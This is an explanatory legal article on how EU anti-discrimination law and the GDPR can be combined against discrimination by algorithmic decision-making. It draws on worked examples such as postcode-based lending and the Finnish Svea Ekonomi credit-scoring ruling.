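# Using anti-discrimination law and data protection law together against discrimination by AI

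## The two laws and the authorities that enforce them

Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified disadvantage to a protected group that results from an automated or AI-assisted decision, whether or not anyone intended it. The decision may concern a loan, a job application, an insurance premium or a check for benefit fraud. The software may be a machine-learning model or a simple list of rules. A group is protected if the law forbids unequal treatment based on a characteristic its members share, such as sex or ethnic origin. Lawyers call that characteristic a protected ground.

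People in Europe can use two bodies of law against discrimination by AI. Anti-discrimination law forbids discriminatory outcomes, however an organisation arrived at them. Data protection law controls how organisations use information about identifiable people. Its main text is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Each law has its own public authorities. Equality bodies assist victims of discrimination, and data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the makers and users of some AI systems. In *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, Xenidis (2025) stresses that such AI-specific rules complement equality law and do not replace it.

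### How an algorithm comes to discriminate

Most of these systems use machine learning. A developer gives a computer a large set of past cases, the computer finds which features correlated with the result of interest, and the organisation applies those correlations to new people. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) argues for relying on the two laws in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. The study follows the researchers Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst in tracing where discrimination enters this process.

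Discrimination can start with the target, which is what the model is meant to predict. Employers have no direct measure of a "good employee", so the developer picks something measurable, such as seldom arriving late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live farther from work and sit in more traffic, a model that predicts punctuality will rank them low even when they do the job better than their colleagues.

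The labels in past cases may also reflect old prejudice. In the 1980s, a British medical school with far more applicants than places built a program to sort them, using earlier admission files as examples of correct decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, although nobody had written a rule to do so. The human selectors had favoured other candidates, and the program reproduced that pattern.

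Skewed samples have a similar effect. If police officers have stopped members of one ethnic group more often than others, police records will overstate that group's share of crime. A model trained on those records will then direct more officers to the same streets, where they will record more crime, and the new data will seem to confirm the earlier records.

Deleting the protected ground from the data does not solve any of these problems, because the model can still use proxies, which are neutral-looking features that correlate with a protected ground. A bank's model may contain nothing about ethnic origin and still give lower scores to everyone in a postcode where most residents belong to one minority. Deleting the postcode as well may help, but if the postcode also helps predict who repays, the bank loses some accuracy. Much of the legal argument in such cases is about whether the bank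 should have to accept that loss.

Having a human sign off at the end does not change much either. People tend to follow a computer's recommendation, especially when they lack the time or knowledge to question it. According to Xenidis, systems that support a human decision are the most widespread kind.

### What anti-discrimination law forbids

The EU legislates on discrimination mostly through directives, which require each member state to pass national law that achieves a set result but allow it to go further. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), known as the Racial Equality Directive, contains the basic definitions, and the later directives use nearly the same words.

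Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. A lender discriminates directly if it turns people away because they are Roma, or if its model takes ethnic origin as an input and lowers applicants' scores because of it.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the organisation can objectively justify it. The organisation must have a legitimate aim, and its means must be appropriate and necessary to achieve it. Indirect discrimination does not have to be intentional. *Non-discrimination law in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) points out that an organisation is still responsible even if it can prove it did not know its AI system discriminated.

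Their worked example involves no AI, but it follows the steps a court would take with an algorithm. In 2014 the Dutch insurer Dazure asked the national equality body for advice on a life insurance policy it sold online. People on low incomes die earlier on average, so the insurer wanted to charge them more. It asked customers for their postcode and looked up the average income there, rather than asking for their own income. In the Netherlands low income correlates with an immigrant background, so the practice raised the average price for people with that background.

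The equality body found no direct discrimination, since the insurer, Dazure, had used postcode and not ethnicity. It did find that a neutral practice had caused a particular disadvantage, so it considered whether the practice was justified. It accepted the aim of offering cheap insurance with little paperwork. Two academic experts confirmed that income predicts life expectancy, which made the postcode an appropriate means. On necessity, the body concluded that the disadvantage was proportionate and that no equally practical alternative avoided indirect discrimination, so Dazure could keep using postcodes. This is a fairly lenient reading of "necessary", because it counts convenience in the organisation's favour, and another court or equality body might well be stricter.

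Whether discrimination counts as direct matters because EU law provides no such general defence for direct discrimination. The directives allow only specific exceptions, such as a characteristic that a particular job genuinely requires. For age, member states may also permit direct differences of treatment at work if a legitimate aim, for example in employment policy, justifies them. A lender cannot rely on a job requirement, so a finding of direct ethnic discrimination would in practice decide the case against it.

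Xenidis expects judges to treat most proxy cases as indirect discrimination, except where the proxy is "inextricably" linked to a protected ground. In *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the European Commission, Gerards and Xenidis (2021) worry that courts may classify algorithmic cases as indirect discrimination simply because nobody can trace what happened inside the model, which would give defendants the wider set of justifications available in indirect cases.

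The European Convention on Human Rights also prohibits discrimination. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Article 14 guarantees the Convention's rights without discrimination "on any ground such as" sex, race, religion, property, birth "or other status". This list is open, so judges can add grounds, whereas the EU directives protect only six. The European Court of Human Rights recognises direct and indirect discrimination and applies the same test to both. A measure is justified if it pursues a legitimate aim and the means are reasonably proportionate to that aim.

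Article 14 applies only in connection with another Convention right, such as the right to respect for private life. Protocol 12 to the Convention removes that condition, but only for the states that have ratified it, and 20 had done so by September 2018. The Convention also binds only states, so a person cannot sue a bank under it, though they can complain that the state failed to protect them from the bank. The Convention is therefore most useful where a public body runs the algorithm.

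### Which grounds the EU directives protect, and where

The EU built its protection piece by piece, and the pieces do not match. The Racial Equality Directive covers most of everyday life. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) protects religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment and training, and it expressly leaves out payments by state social security schemes. Sex has a 2006 directive for work, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) for goods and services, and the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 79/7/EEC* (1979) for statutory social security. Together they give this minimum:

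| Protected ground | Work | Goods and services | State social security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes, including housing | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes, but not media content, advertising content or education | Yes, but not survivors' benefits or most family benefits |
| Age | Yes, with extra room for justification | No | No |
| Disability | Yes | No | No |
| Religion or belief | Yes | No | No |
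| Sexual orientation | Yes | No | No |

A bank that refuses a loan because the applicant is 70, or a landlord whose screening software gives gay tenants lower scores, does not breach any EU equality directive. National law may well forbid both, since many member states go beyond the EU minimum, but protection varies by country. Gerards and Xenidis regard this as a massive gap in EU law, because companies have the most reason to profile people and vary their offers and prices in the market for goods and services.

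The sex equality directive's exclusion for advertising applies only to the "content" of adverts. Gerards and Xenidis suggest that the directive might still cover the way an algorithm distributes an advert for housing or health services. When they wrote, no court had ruled on the point.

Some disadvantages fall outside the table. The Racial Equality Directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. Income and place of residence are not protected grounds in any of the directives, although French law, for example, prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability. In the Dazure case, the Dutch equality body remarked that national equal treatment law did not prohibit discrimination by income. An algorithm can also sort people into groups that do not correlate with any protected ground, and anti-discrimination law usually does not protect these people, even if the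 sorting is arbitrary.

Combinations of grounds are also a problem for anti-discrimination law. In Austria, researchers found that a prototype for predicting jobseekers' prospects disadvantaged single mothers and people with a migration background, among others. A single mother with a migration background may lose points on both counts. Lawyers call this intersectional discrimination, and Xenidis notes that the 2023 directive on pay transparency is the only EU directive that fully recognises it.

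### Proving it: a lender with two refusal rates

In an ordinary civil case the claimant must prove the claim, but in discrimination cases the burden of proof can shift to the defendant. Under Article 8 of the Racial Equality Directive, the claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. National rules may allow statistics as evidence. The shift does not apply in criminal proceedings, and states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts. The European Court of Human Rights shifts the burden in a similar way.

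Suppose a lender receives 10,000 online applications a year, 2,000 from people of a minority ethnic origin and 8,000 from everyone else. Its scoring model uses postcode but not ethnicity. The lender refuses 30% of the minority applicants (600 people) and 15% of the others (1,200). If it refused minority applicants at the lower rate, it would refuse 300 fewer of them a year.

One of the 600 goes to court. The directive covers the claim because a loan is a service and ethnic origin is a protected ground in that area. The claimant identifies the scoring model as the neutral practice and the difference in refusal rates as the particular disadvantage. It is unclear whether this is enough to shift the burden of proof, because the directive contains no numerical threshold. The gap also looks larger when expressed as refusals, 30% against 15%, than as approvals, 70% against 85%. Xenidis reports that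 national courts sometimes set a high threshold.

The sample size also matters. With 10,000 applications, the 15-point gap is about sixteen times its standard error (the usual measure of how much such a figure varies by chance), so chance is not a plausible explanation. With 100 applications split in the same proportions, the lender would have refused 6 of 20 minority applicants and 12 of 80 others. The gap would still be 15 points but only about 1.6 standard errors, and the lender could reasonably call it a coincidence.

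If the burden shifts, the lender may dispute the figures. It may also show that existing debts, not postcodes, cause the gap, although it would then have to justify the weight it gives to debts, which is probably easier than justifying the use of postcodes. Or it may defend its use of postcodes. Avoiding loans that people cannot repay is clearly a legitimate aim, and using postcodes is appropriate if they predict default, but it is harder to show that using them is necessary.

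Suppose the lender reruns last year's applications without the postcode and finds that it would refuse 22% of the minority applicants (440) and 16% of the others (1,280). The share of granted loans that go bad would rise from 4.0% to 4.1%, or from 328 loans to about 339. The lender would have about eleven more bad loans a year but refuse 160 fewer minority applicants, so a court would have good reason to find the postcode unnecessary. The lender would have a much stronger case if the number of bad loans had doubled.

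All of this assumes that somebody knows the refusal rates. The applicant is told only that the lender has declined the application. They do not know either refusal rate, which data the model used, how much weight it gave the postcode, or whether the lender ever tested a version without it. They may not even know that a model was involved. The lender may never have recorded anyone's ethnicity, in which case nobody has the figures of 30% and 15%.

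Anti-discrimination law gives the applicant little help in finding out. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues explain that in *Meister*, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that people who suspect discrimination generally have no right under the equality directives to obtain such information from the other side. It is also harder to compare treatment online, because website users see only their own results, while customers in a shop may notice how the staff treat others. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order the makers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, with a presumption against those who refused, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

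### The GDPR rules that matter here

The GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A loan application contains a lot of personal data, and the lender is the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use it. The controller has most of the duties under the GDPR. Police forces investigating crime follow a separate 2016 directive, which provides more limited guarantees.

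Article 5 of the GDPR sets out general principles, and several of them bear on discrimination:

- **Fairness and transparency.** The lender must process data fairly and tell people what it does with them. Hardly anyone reads privacy notices, as Zuiderveen Borgesius concedes, but journalists, researchers and regulators do, and a notice can give them a reason to investigate.
- **Data minimisation.** The lender may use only the data it needs for its purpose, so it should be able to explain what the postcode is for.
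- **Accuracy.** Data must be correct and up to date. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues argue that a data set may breach these principles if its values are systematically skewed against a protected group, or too old to support good predictions.

The GDPR also requires the controller to be able to show that it complies. A regulator can therefore ask the lender to account for its model before anyone has produced statistics that suggest discrimination, whereas a claimant in court must first present evidence of it.

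Article 9 gives stronger protection to special category data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may use these data only with explicit consent or under another listed exception. The Court of Justice interprets the category broadly, to include data that merely reveal such a characteristic. Sex and age, which the equality directives cover, are not special categories. Article 9 can also hinder checks for discrimination, because a lender that wants to compare its refusal rates by ethnic origin needs data that the article restricts.

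The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people's rights, before starting any processing that is likely to put those rights at high risk. The GDPR always requires one for certain uses, including fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The assessment must cover discrimination, among other risks. In the lender's case, it would ideally include the comparison with and without the postcode.

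Under the right of access in Article 15, individuals can ask an organisation for the data it holds on them and, where it makes automated decisions, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice has confirmed that this includes a right to an explanation. The refused applicant might learn from the answer that the postcode lowered their score, and could then look up who lives there, but they would not learn how the lender treated the other 9,999 applicants.

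Article 22 is usually read as prohibiting decisions that an organisation takes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The prohibition does not apply if the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or contract must at least offer a human review and let the person give their view and contest the result.

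The weak point of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee considers the model's recommendation, rather than just rubber-stamping it, and then refuses the loan, the article does not apply. The version of this rule in the EU's previous data protection law had almost no practical effect, and in 2018 Zuiderveen Borgesius thought it remained to be seen whether the new one would do better. The Court of Justice has since applied Article 22 to some credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. The text of Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, gives people a broader right to know the reasoning behind data processing whenever someone applies the results to them, even if the decision is not fully automated.

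### Equality bodies and data protection authorities compared

Both kinds of authority take complaints from the public, but their powers differ a good deal:

| | Equality bodies | Data protection authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | People who believe they are victims of discrimination; some bodies also open cases themselves | Anyone who believes that the use of their personal data breaks the GDPR; authorities also open cases themselves |
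| Inspection | Some can compel answers, others can only ask | Can enter premises, carry out audits, demand information and examine data systems |
| Binding orders | Some | Yes, up to a ban on the processing |
| Fines | Some can impose sanctions | Yes, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Going to court | Some support victims or sue in their own name | Can refer or bring breaches to court under national rules |

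The right-hand column is much the same across the EU because the GDPR is a regulation and applies directly in every member state. Fines vary mainly for public bodies, because each country decides whether its data protection authority may fine them. The person harmed normally has to go to court to get compensation.

Equality bodies have no such common set of rules. Article 13 of the Racial Equality Directive required each state to have a body that gives victims independent assistance, conducts surveys, publishes reports and makes recommendations. It did not require that the body have the power to investigate, decide cases or impose penalties, and it covered only racial and ethnic origin. Later law added sex, and many countries voluntarily added other grounds. Some bodies decide cases, while others mostly advise. France gives the work to its Defender of Rights, which also has duties unrelated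 to discrimination, while Italy has a National Office against Racial Discrimination.

The power to demand information probably matters most for algorithms. The Finnish Non-Discrimination Ombudsman can send public administrations requests that they must answer. Xenidis found that equality bodies elsewhere often learn that a system exists from press investigations, campaign groups or informal contacts, and that public authorities leave some of their questions unanswered. Such a body may have a clear legal mandate over a discriminatory model but no practical way to find out about it. Xenidis also observes that there are still very few cases of algorithmic discrimination, and that lawyers often frame them as data protection disputes.

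In some countries, equality bodies can sue in the public interest without a named victim, a power particularly well suited to this kind of harm. The Belgian body sued the firm Feryn, which had said it would not recruit people of a certain ethnic origin. In 2008 the Court of Justice accepted that such a statement could be direct discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward. Two EU directives of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, strengthen equality bodies' independence, resources and role in court, and call for staff and equipment that would let them assess automated systems themselves.

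## The 2018 Council of Europe study and its case for the two laws

Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands, wrote the 2018 study for the Council of Europe's anti-discrimination department. The department wanted to know where AI causes discrimination, which legal safeguards existed, and what equality bodies and other human rights monitors could do. He concluded that anti-discrimination law and data protection law are the most relevant safeguards, and that both could help if authorities enforced them effectively.

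He based this on a literature review, which he calls a "quick scan", rather than a count of cases that either law had resolved. There were few cases to count, since the GDPR had applied for only a few months. He described data protection law as "largely untested as a non-discrimination tool", so his argument about that law was a prediction. In 2020 he published a journal version, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, with the same core argument and caveats.

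### Why these two laws

Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks AI probably causes indirect discrimination by accident more often than people use it to discriminate on purpose. A law that punished only intentional discrimination would therefore miss most of the harm. The ban on indirect discrimination applies to the effects of a practice, so it also covers accidental discrimination.

The rules on indirect discrimination also help against organisations that hide their intent to discriminate. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, imagine a company that wants to avoid dark-skinned customers. It discovers that 90% of the people who drive a certain car model, live in a certain postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. The company can then turn that group away without recording anyone's skin colour. A claimant might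 never prove the motive, but under these rules the effect is enough.

Somebody still has to notice the effect, and the organisation may be as unaware of it as the victims. Even researchers who detect it can be unable to find its cause. The 2020 article describes an experiment in which Datta and colleagues simulated internet users, declared some of them male and others female, and recorded the adverts Google showed them. The "men" more often saw adverts from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries, but the advertising system was too opaque for the researchers to establish why.

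Data protection law helps show whether someone has broken anti-discrimination law, because its duties do not depend on a complaint. Organisations must assess the impact of a high-risk use of personal data before it starts, when there are no victims yet, and the data protection authority can inspect systems that a rejected applicant will never see.

Other laws could also help against discrimination by AI. Consumer law may protect people from manipulative advertising, competition law matters more when the company that discriminates has a monopoly, and freedom of information laws can give journalists access to public-sector systems. Zuiderveen Borgesius leaves these laws aside, noting that hardly anyone had explored how to apply them to AI. But the lack of research in 2018 does not show that they are less useful. He has a better reason for rejecting self-regulation, because companies' ethical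 principles for AI are not binding and tend to be vague, and some companies may adopt them to put off real regulation.

### The work it built on

The idea of using the two laws together was about ten years old in 2018. In 2008, Schreurs and colleagues examined how both apply when private companies use group profiles, which describe a category of people rather than one person. Machine learning later made this practice routine. In 2013, Gellert and colleagues compared the two laws more generally, as fundamental rights, and argued that they had come to work in similar ways, through public authorities, set procedures and rights for individuals.

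In a 2018 article on EU law, Hacker argued that victims of algorithmic discrimination would struggle to prove their case without access to the data and the model, and that the GDPR's audits and impact assessments could provide the missing evidence. The Council of Europe study gives the two laws very similar roles.

Earlier authors had concentrated on EU law. Zuiderveen Borgesius says he added the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds countries outside the EU, and a proposed way to decide whether a particular sector needs new rules. The 2018 study also contains practical advice for equality bodies, including advice to cooperate with data protection authorities.

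Later authors have largely accepted the pairing. *Algorithmic Discrimination*, an introduction for law students by Živković and Ducato, analyses the same two branches of law because the literature has identified them as the most relevant. It relies heavily on the 2018 study, however, so its choice reflects that study's influence more than it independently confirms the pairing. The Council of Europe published a further study on the subject by Bartoletti and Xenidis in 2023.

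### What is weak in anti-discrimination law

A person with solid evidence of indirect discrimination can still find it hard to predict whether a court will agree. The ban is an open standard rather than a clear rule, because the outcome may depend on whether the practice was proportionate. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2026) illustrated this in the lecture *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions* with a case from the United States. The Princeton Review sold online tutoring for a university entrance test at prices that depended on the customer's postcode. The same course ranged from $6,600 in some areas to $8,400, or 27% more, in others. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2015 that Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price.

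Under the EU test, pricing by postcode is a neutral practice, but it put an ethnic group at a disadvantage. A judge would probably accept profit as a legitimate aim, but it is much less certain that the price differences were proportionate. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that this would depend on the product, since a surcharge on groceries is worse than one on caviar, and on the size of the difference, since 25% is worse than 1%. Neither the company setting its prices nor a customer considering a lawsuit can be sure how a judge would rule.

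Hidden effects are a more basic problem because they stop cases from starting. The 2020 article gives several reasons why people cannot see how these systems work. Most people lack the technical knowledge. Even the developers may not know how a system will behave once it receives real data. Companies and governments can also refuse to disclose details by citing trade or state secrets. Better explanations would help people who lack technical knowledge but would do little about the other obstacles.

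The remaining weakness of anti-discrimination law is its closed list of six grounds, since an algorithm can sort people by thousands of features unrelated to any of them. Data protection law is not limited to a list of grounds, which is a large part of its appeal, but it has other gaps.

### What is weak in data protection law

Zuiderveen Borgesius's first caveat is about enforcement. Before the GDPR, many organisations did not take data protection law seriously, and many authorities could not impose serious sanctions. The GDPR gave authorities in the EU stronger powers, but in 2020 he still described them as overburdened. This caveat probably weakens his argument the most, because the case for data protection law depends on regulators using powers that individuals lack, and an authority can make little use of its power to inspect without staff to carry out inspections.

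The next caveat is that the GDPR may not cover the models themselves. Suppose a bank analyses its customers' payment records and concludes that 80% of the people living in postcode F-67075 pay their bills late. The payment records are personal data, so the GDPR applies while the bank analyses them. The conclusion is about an area, not an identifiable person, so in his view it is not personal data. The GDPR applies again when the bank uses the conclusion to assess a resident who applies for a loan.

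Because of the gap in the middle, residents can ask the bank what data it holds on them, but they have no right to correct a statement about their postcode, even though it determines how the bank treats them. Even an accurate statement can lead to wrong decisions. If the bank refuses everyone in an area with 1,000 residents, it also refuses the 200 who pay on time.

Like the ban on indirect discrimination, much of data protection law consists of broad norms such as "fairness". The same text has to cover hospitals, shops and tax offices, and lawmakers do not have to rewrite it for every new technology, but it can be unclear what it requires in a given case. Guidance from regulators reduces this uncertainty somewhat. Between 1995 and 2018, the EU's data protection authorities jointly adopted more than 250 guidelines and opinions on subjects such as camera surveillance, the workplace and automated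 decisions. A claimant who uses both laws still has to rely on vague standards, since fairness is no more precise than proportionality.

His list also includes the obstacle that Article 9 creates for organisations that want to check their own systems for bias.

Finally, if a model combines a great many features, it may be impossible to explain one decision in terms a person can use. Even a clear explanation leaves the person to work out whether the reasons were acceptable. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns against making people responsible for defending themselves against discrimination, and a right to an explanation does that if it is the only protection. Explanations are more useful to a lawyer or an equality body that can compare those given to many people.

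### Where the laws overlap and where they leave gaps

The equality directives and Article 9 of the GDPR both contain lists of characteristics, and the lists only partly match:

| Characteristic | Protected by the EU equality directives? | Special category data under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes, at work and in goods, services and social security | Yes |
| Religion or belief | At work only | Yes |
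| Sexual orientation | At work only | Yes |
| Disability and health | Disability, at work only | Yes, as health data |
| Sex | Yes, in most areas | No |
| Age | At work only | No |
| Political opinion | Not listed | Yes |
| Trade union membership | Not listed | Yes |
| Poverty or low income | No | No |
| Web browser or house number | No | No |

The GDPR adds most where the directives protect a characteristic only at work. For example, if a landlord's software uses data on tenants' sexual orientation and scores gay tenants lower, the landlord needs explicit consent or another Article 9 exception to use that data. The same applies to an insurer that records its customers' religion. Article 9 also covers political opinions and trade union membership, which the directives do not expressly protect.

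Article 9 of the GDPR does not cover sex or age. A lender that feeds applicants' sex into its model can still face a discrimination claim. Outside work, however, discrimination law's list of protected grounds does not help an older person either. The GDPR's general rules on fairness, accuracy and automated decisions apply to both sex and age, because they cover all personal data.

Disability and health are close but not identical. A short illness is health data, for example, but usually not a disability.

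The two laws can cover different conduct even where both columns have a "yes". Article 9 restricts the use of certain data, while the directives forbid certain treatment and outcomes. If a model disadvantages an ethnic minority through its use of postcodes, and the organisation neither holds nor infers anyone's ethnic origin, Article 9 may not apply, but the ban on indirect discrimination still applies.

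### Groups that no law names

The bottom rows of the table are the hardest to deal with. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of an electricity company that looks for customers likely to leave unpaid bills. It finds that among people with a certain car model, postcode and range of birth years, 5% disappear owing an average of €1,000. It then demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in the group and only €100 from their neighbours.

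In a group of 1,000 customers, 50 would leave debts and the company would lose €50,000. To protect itself, it collects €1 million in deposits, €950,000 of it from people who always pay. If most people in the group have dark skin and most of their neighbours are white, they can claim indirect discrimination and the company has to justify the deposit. They have no such claim if the group has the same mix of ethnic origins, ages and sexes as the rest of the country, even though the 950 reliable customers lose the use of the same amount of money in both cases.

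Real companies have made similar distinctions. Some Dutch car insurers charged more if the customer's house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C, presumably because past data linked such addresses to more accidents. Customers could reasonably question whether their house number was relevant to their driving. An American online shop charged more in rural areas, where competitors were hours away, than in big cities. People in rural areas were poorer on average, so poorer people generally paid more, although the shop probably did not intend this.

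Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not claim that every such distinction is unfair. Insurers have to distinguish between risks to some extent, and many people find it reasonable that high-risk customers pay more. But if insurers divide people too finely, some can no longer afford cover, and insurance no longer serves its purpose of spreading risk.

Some of these people still have an equality claim. As in the Dazure case, a practice that makes the poor pay more may also put an ethnic minority at a disadvantage, and the company then has to justify it. Prediction errors can also disadvantage minorities, because developers generally have less data about them and a pattern that holds for the majority may not hold for a smaller group. One example in the 2020 article is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists found that it was right 61% of the time, but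 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk label. When errors are spread evenly across groups, anti-discrimination law does little for the people they affect.

The GDPR gives them more protection, but not much. An online shop might notice that users of a certain browser are willing to pay more and raise its prices for them. (Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no shop that did this, although a travel site had shown more expensive hotels to Apple users.) If the shop uses personal data, it has to tell customers what it does with the data. The rule on solely automated decisions probably does not apply to a small surcharge, since regulators have mentioned prices so high that they effectively shut someone out. The rule is more likely to apply to the €1,000 deposit, and a customer might then obtain a human review. But no provision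 of the GDPR specifies whether a browser or a house number is an acceptable reason to charge more, so a court would have to decide that by interpreting the requirement to process personal data "fairly".

Lawmakers could instead make the list of protected grounds open-ended. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, and Article 14 of the European Convention uses similar words. This wording could cover a house number, but Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the European Court of Human Rights reads "other status" in the light of the listed examples and does not accept every distinction. A fully open list would also leave judges to decide which of countless commercial distinctions need a justification, and a company with good statistics might often be able to provide one.

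### Can data protection law carry this much weight?

Critics of this approach object that data protection law cannot make up for weak enforcement of equality law. A data protection authority checks whether an organisation had a legal basis for using data, informed people properly and assessed the risks. An organisation can meet many of these requirements conscientiously and still run a model that disadvantages a minority. The authority may also lack staff who can recognise indirect discrimination. If a country's equality body has no investigators, passing its work to another overstretched authority still leaves the country short of them.

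Victims also lose out if a court finds only that an organisation processed data unlawfully. The court then treats the case as a technical fault in data handling. It does not recognise that the organisation treated people worse because of their origin or sex, or address the disadvantage their group faces.

Zuiderveen Borgesius can fairly reply to the charge of substitution that he never proposed it. He wanted governments to give both kinds of authority enough money and powers, and he recommended that equality bodies hire computer scientists and consider bringing test cases themselves. Some of the work need not be expensive, since investigators can often discover a problem by comparing a system's inputs with its outputs. The point about victims is also less serious if a discrimination claim follows a data protection finding, as the law allows.

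The worry that equality law will stay undeveloped is harder to answer. Xenidis found that lawyers often present these cases as data protection disputes. They have good reason to, since they can show that a bank failed to explain a decision without showing how it treated an entire group. But if a judge decides the case on that point, later claimants will still have no precedent on how large a difference in refusal rates shifts the burden of proof, when a proxy is so close to a protected ground that using it is direct discrimination, or how much accuracy a lender must give up to avoid harm.

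Supporters of the combined approach can reply that equality law lacks precedents mainly because victims lack evidence. If victims can obtain that evidence through data protection law, more discrimination cases should reach the courts. This is plausible, but it depends on what claimants and authorities do with the information. A claimant who wins on data protection grounds may see no reason to pay for a second case. The criticism is therefore a better argument for bringing both claims together than for leaving data protection law out.

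### General AI regulation after the AI Act

In 2018 Zuiderveen Borgesius thought people would probably need more protection than the two laws gave them, but he advised against a general law on AI because a chess computer and a system that predicts crime pose very different risks. In the 2020 article he compared the task to regulating the industrial revolution, which no legislature could have done with one statute. Countries instead passed separate laws on workplace safety, consumer protection and the environment.

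He suggested that lawmakers take one sector at a time and ask which rules already apply there, what those rules are for, what risks algorithms bring, and whether the algorithms undermine the purpose of the rules. The answers would differ by sector. In criminal justice, a false prediction may lead to an arrest, so the presumption of innocence matters a great deal, while in advertising it may lead only to an irrelevant advert. The EU already had a sector rule of this type, a 2016 regulation that requires investment firms to ensure their compliance staff have a general understanding of how the firms' trading algorithms work.

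The EU nevertheless adopted a general law, the AI Act, in 2024. The act is partly in line with his advice, because most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use, for example in recruitment or lending. But the main duties for high-risk systems are much the same in every sector. Developers of recruitment systems and credit-scoring systems, for example, must all examine their training data for bias. He wanted sector rules to establish which differences in treatment are fair in hiring or in lending, and the act does not do this.

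The act also has a version of the closed-list problem, because regulators define its high-risk categories in advance. Its list covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not of car insurance, so a car insurance surcharge for house number 4A falls outside it. An article published by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, criticises this approach because it leaves little room for harms that people discover only after a system is in use, and because affected communities have few ways to trigger a new assessment. The article also criticises the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend the act, for letting providers decide whether their own systems are high-risk.

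Zuiderveen Borgesius has since added the AI Act to his recommendations. In his April 2026 lecture, he called for strict enforcement of anti-discrimination law, data protection law and the AI Act in the short term. The act's rules were then due to apply from 2 August, with some exceptions. He still thought that new, sector-specific rules might be necessary in the longer term, partly because, as he had argued in 2018, many anti-discrimination statutes do not protect people from discrimination for being poor.

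## A Finnish lender judged by both authorities

Svea Ekonomi, a Swedish finance company, has offered credit in Finland to people buying from online shops and other retailers. Two Finnish authorities examined how it chose its borrowers. The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company on 21 March 2018, two months before the GDPR began to apply, and the Data Protection Ombudsman did so about a year later. According to Xenidis, the tribunal's ruling was still, in late 2025, the only well-known Finnish judgment on automated discrimination.

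### How the score worked

In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and Svea refused him. He spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated rural area. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* gives the fullest account of what followed. When he asked for reasons, Svea first replied that it did not have to give any, then said it had relied on a score from an outside service. It conceded that such scores can differ a lot from an applicant's own circumstances and may seem unfair.

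The man complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, an equality body, which investigated for more than a year. It found that Svea had consulted its own records, the credit data file that lists people's payment defaults, and the outside score. The first two contained nothing against him, so the decision was based on the score. Svea had not looked into his income or financial situation, or asked about them on the application form.

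The scoring system calculated what percentage of each population group had a poor credit history and awarded points accordingly. Men default more often than women, so men got fewer points. Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers, who are a minority in Finland. The man's age and address also counted. He would have met Svea's criteria if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

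Discrimination was much easier to prove here than in the earlier example of the lender with two refusal rates, because sex and language were inputs to the score. The ombudsman did not need statistics on thousands of other applicants, but could change one of those inputs and see whether the answer changed. The same test would reveal little about a model that inferred an applicant's sex from other data, such as shopping habits.

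### The tribunal's ruling

The ombudsman tried to settle the dispute and, when that failed, took it to the tribunal. The tribunal found multiple discrimination, meaning discrimination on several grounds. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes the discrimination as direct, as does Xenidis.

The man got this result largely because of Finnish law. Of the four characteristics, the EU directives clearly protect borrowers only on the basis of sex, and they do not list language. The Finnish ombudsman's mandate is wider and, according to Equinet, extends to "other" personal characteristics. In a country whose law provided only the EU minimum, Svea could probably have removed sex from the score and kept the other three characteristics, unless a court treated language as a proxy for ethnic origin.

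Finland's *Non-discrimination Act* (Ministry of Justice, 2014) leaves sex discrimination to an older act on equality between women and men. The tribunal oversees both acts, so the man did not have to split his case in two, and it found that Svea had breached both.

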